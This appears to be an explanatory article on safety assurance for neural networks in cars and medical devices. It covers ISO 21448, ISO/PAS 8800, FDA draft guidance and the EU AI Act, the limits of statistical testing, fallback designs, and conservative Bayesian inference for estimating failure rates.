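Standards for road vehicles let the developer choose the fallback. ISO 21448, the source of the terms "functional insufficiency" and "triggering condition", became a full international standard in 2022. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

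ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives more specific guidance on AI in road vehicles, covering dataset quality, monitoring after release, and the argument that a system is safe. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must convert or withdraw within six years. Neither document sets a minimum amount of training data or a universal error limit, so developers have to choose and justify their own targets.

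The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published draft recommendations for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which are non-binding and marked "Not for implementation". The draft recommends that manufacturers use representative data for development, testing and monitoring, and check performance in subgroups of patients. It also recommends that they describe the device's users, the setting in which it will work and compatible sensors.

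The FDA warns that changes in the systems supplying a device's inputs can affect its performance without users noticing. *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, a HealthExec article, quotes the agency's advice that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. In its draft guidance, the agency also warns manufacturers not to call model tuning "validation", as AI researchers often do, because in device regulation the word means objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use.

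The final version has taken a long time. FDA's device centre listed it as only a second-tier priority in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. FDA issued the final version of a related document on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. That document explains how manufacturers can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI model, which could include retraining a glucose forecaster as patients change. Manufacturers still have to decide how much data is enough and convince FDA's reviewers.

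The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties do not apply yet. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this but does not specify a design. Article 10 requires training data that suit the setting where people will use the system.

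The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the act lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside approval. In the original act, these products include many medical devices. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, but the EU must take its requirements into account when writing new rules for approving vehicles.

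### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Developers cannot meet all these requirements just by testing the finished system, because confirming a very low failure rate would take far too long. Suppose a system may fail dangerously at most once in a billion hours, a common target for the worst failures in civil aviation. By the same calculation as for fatal crashes, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. Even 10,000 systems running day and night would need 34 years.

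The usual reply is that testing is only part of the evidence. In a safety case, developers divide the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and support each with evidence. For the pump, one claim might be that the software never allows more active insulin than the fallback can handle. Engineers could prove this about a short program without knowing anything about the network. Another would be that the assumed insulin sensitivity is high enough for every intended user, and supporting that claim requires patient data.

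A fallback can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If it fails to rescue the system in one of every 10,000 network failures, the network can fail once in 100,000 hours and the whole system still meets the target of one failure in a billion hours. Engineers can demonstrate the network's failure rate in 300,000 hours of testing, or about four months with 100 systems. The fallback would need about 30,000 successful rescues, some of which they could simulate. But the rescues have to represent the situations in which the network actually fails, which engineers know least about.

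*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes combining evidence from development with evidence from operation. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited belief and assumes the worst about everything that belief leaves open. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, based on how developers built and checked a network, that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. That leaves a 10% chance that the assessor is wrong, and in the worst case the network would then fail on every demand, so the expected probability of failure could be as high as about 10%.

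Now suppose the network handles *n* demands without failing. If ε is one in 10,000 and θ is 0.9, the worst-case expected probability of failure is

$$\max_{p > \varepsilon}\; \frac{\theta\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,p(1-p)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

After 10,000 demands, this is about 1.04 in 10,000. If the assessor had started with 50% confidence, it would be 1.28 in 10,000, so the initial confidence matters little by then. However, the result can never fall below ε, no matter how many demands the network handles. To support a target of one in a billion this way, the assessor would need strong evidence from development for a rate that low, and there is no generally accepted way to produce such evidence for a deep network.

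The calculation also assumes that demands are independent and that operating conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that changing conditions are a major problem for every argument based on experience in use. Hodge and colleagues add that a safety guarantee may not hold outside the conditions for which developers established it. A safety case therefore needs evidence that the system will recognise when it leaves those conditions, and a plan for responding to the alarm.

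Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting how people can use the system while evidence is limited, and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. A robotaxi might start on dry streets at low speed, where it needs less distance to stop. A pump might start with a low limit on active insulin, though too low a limit would leave its wearer with high glucose.
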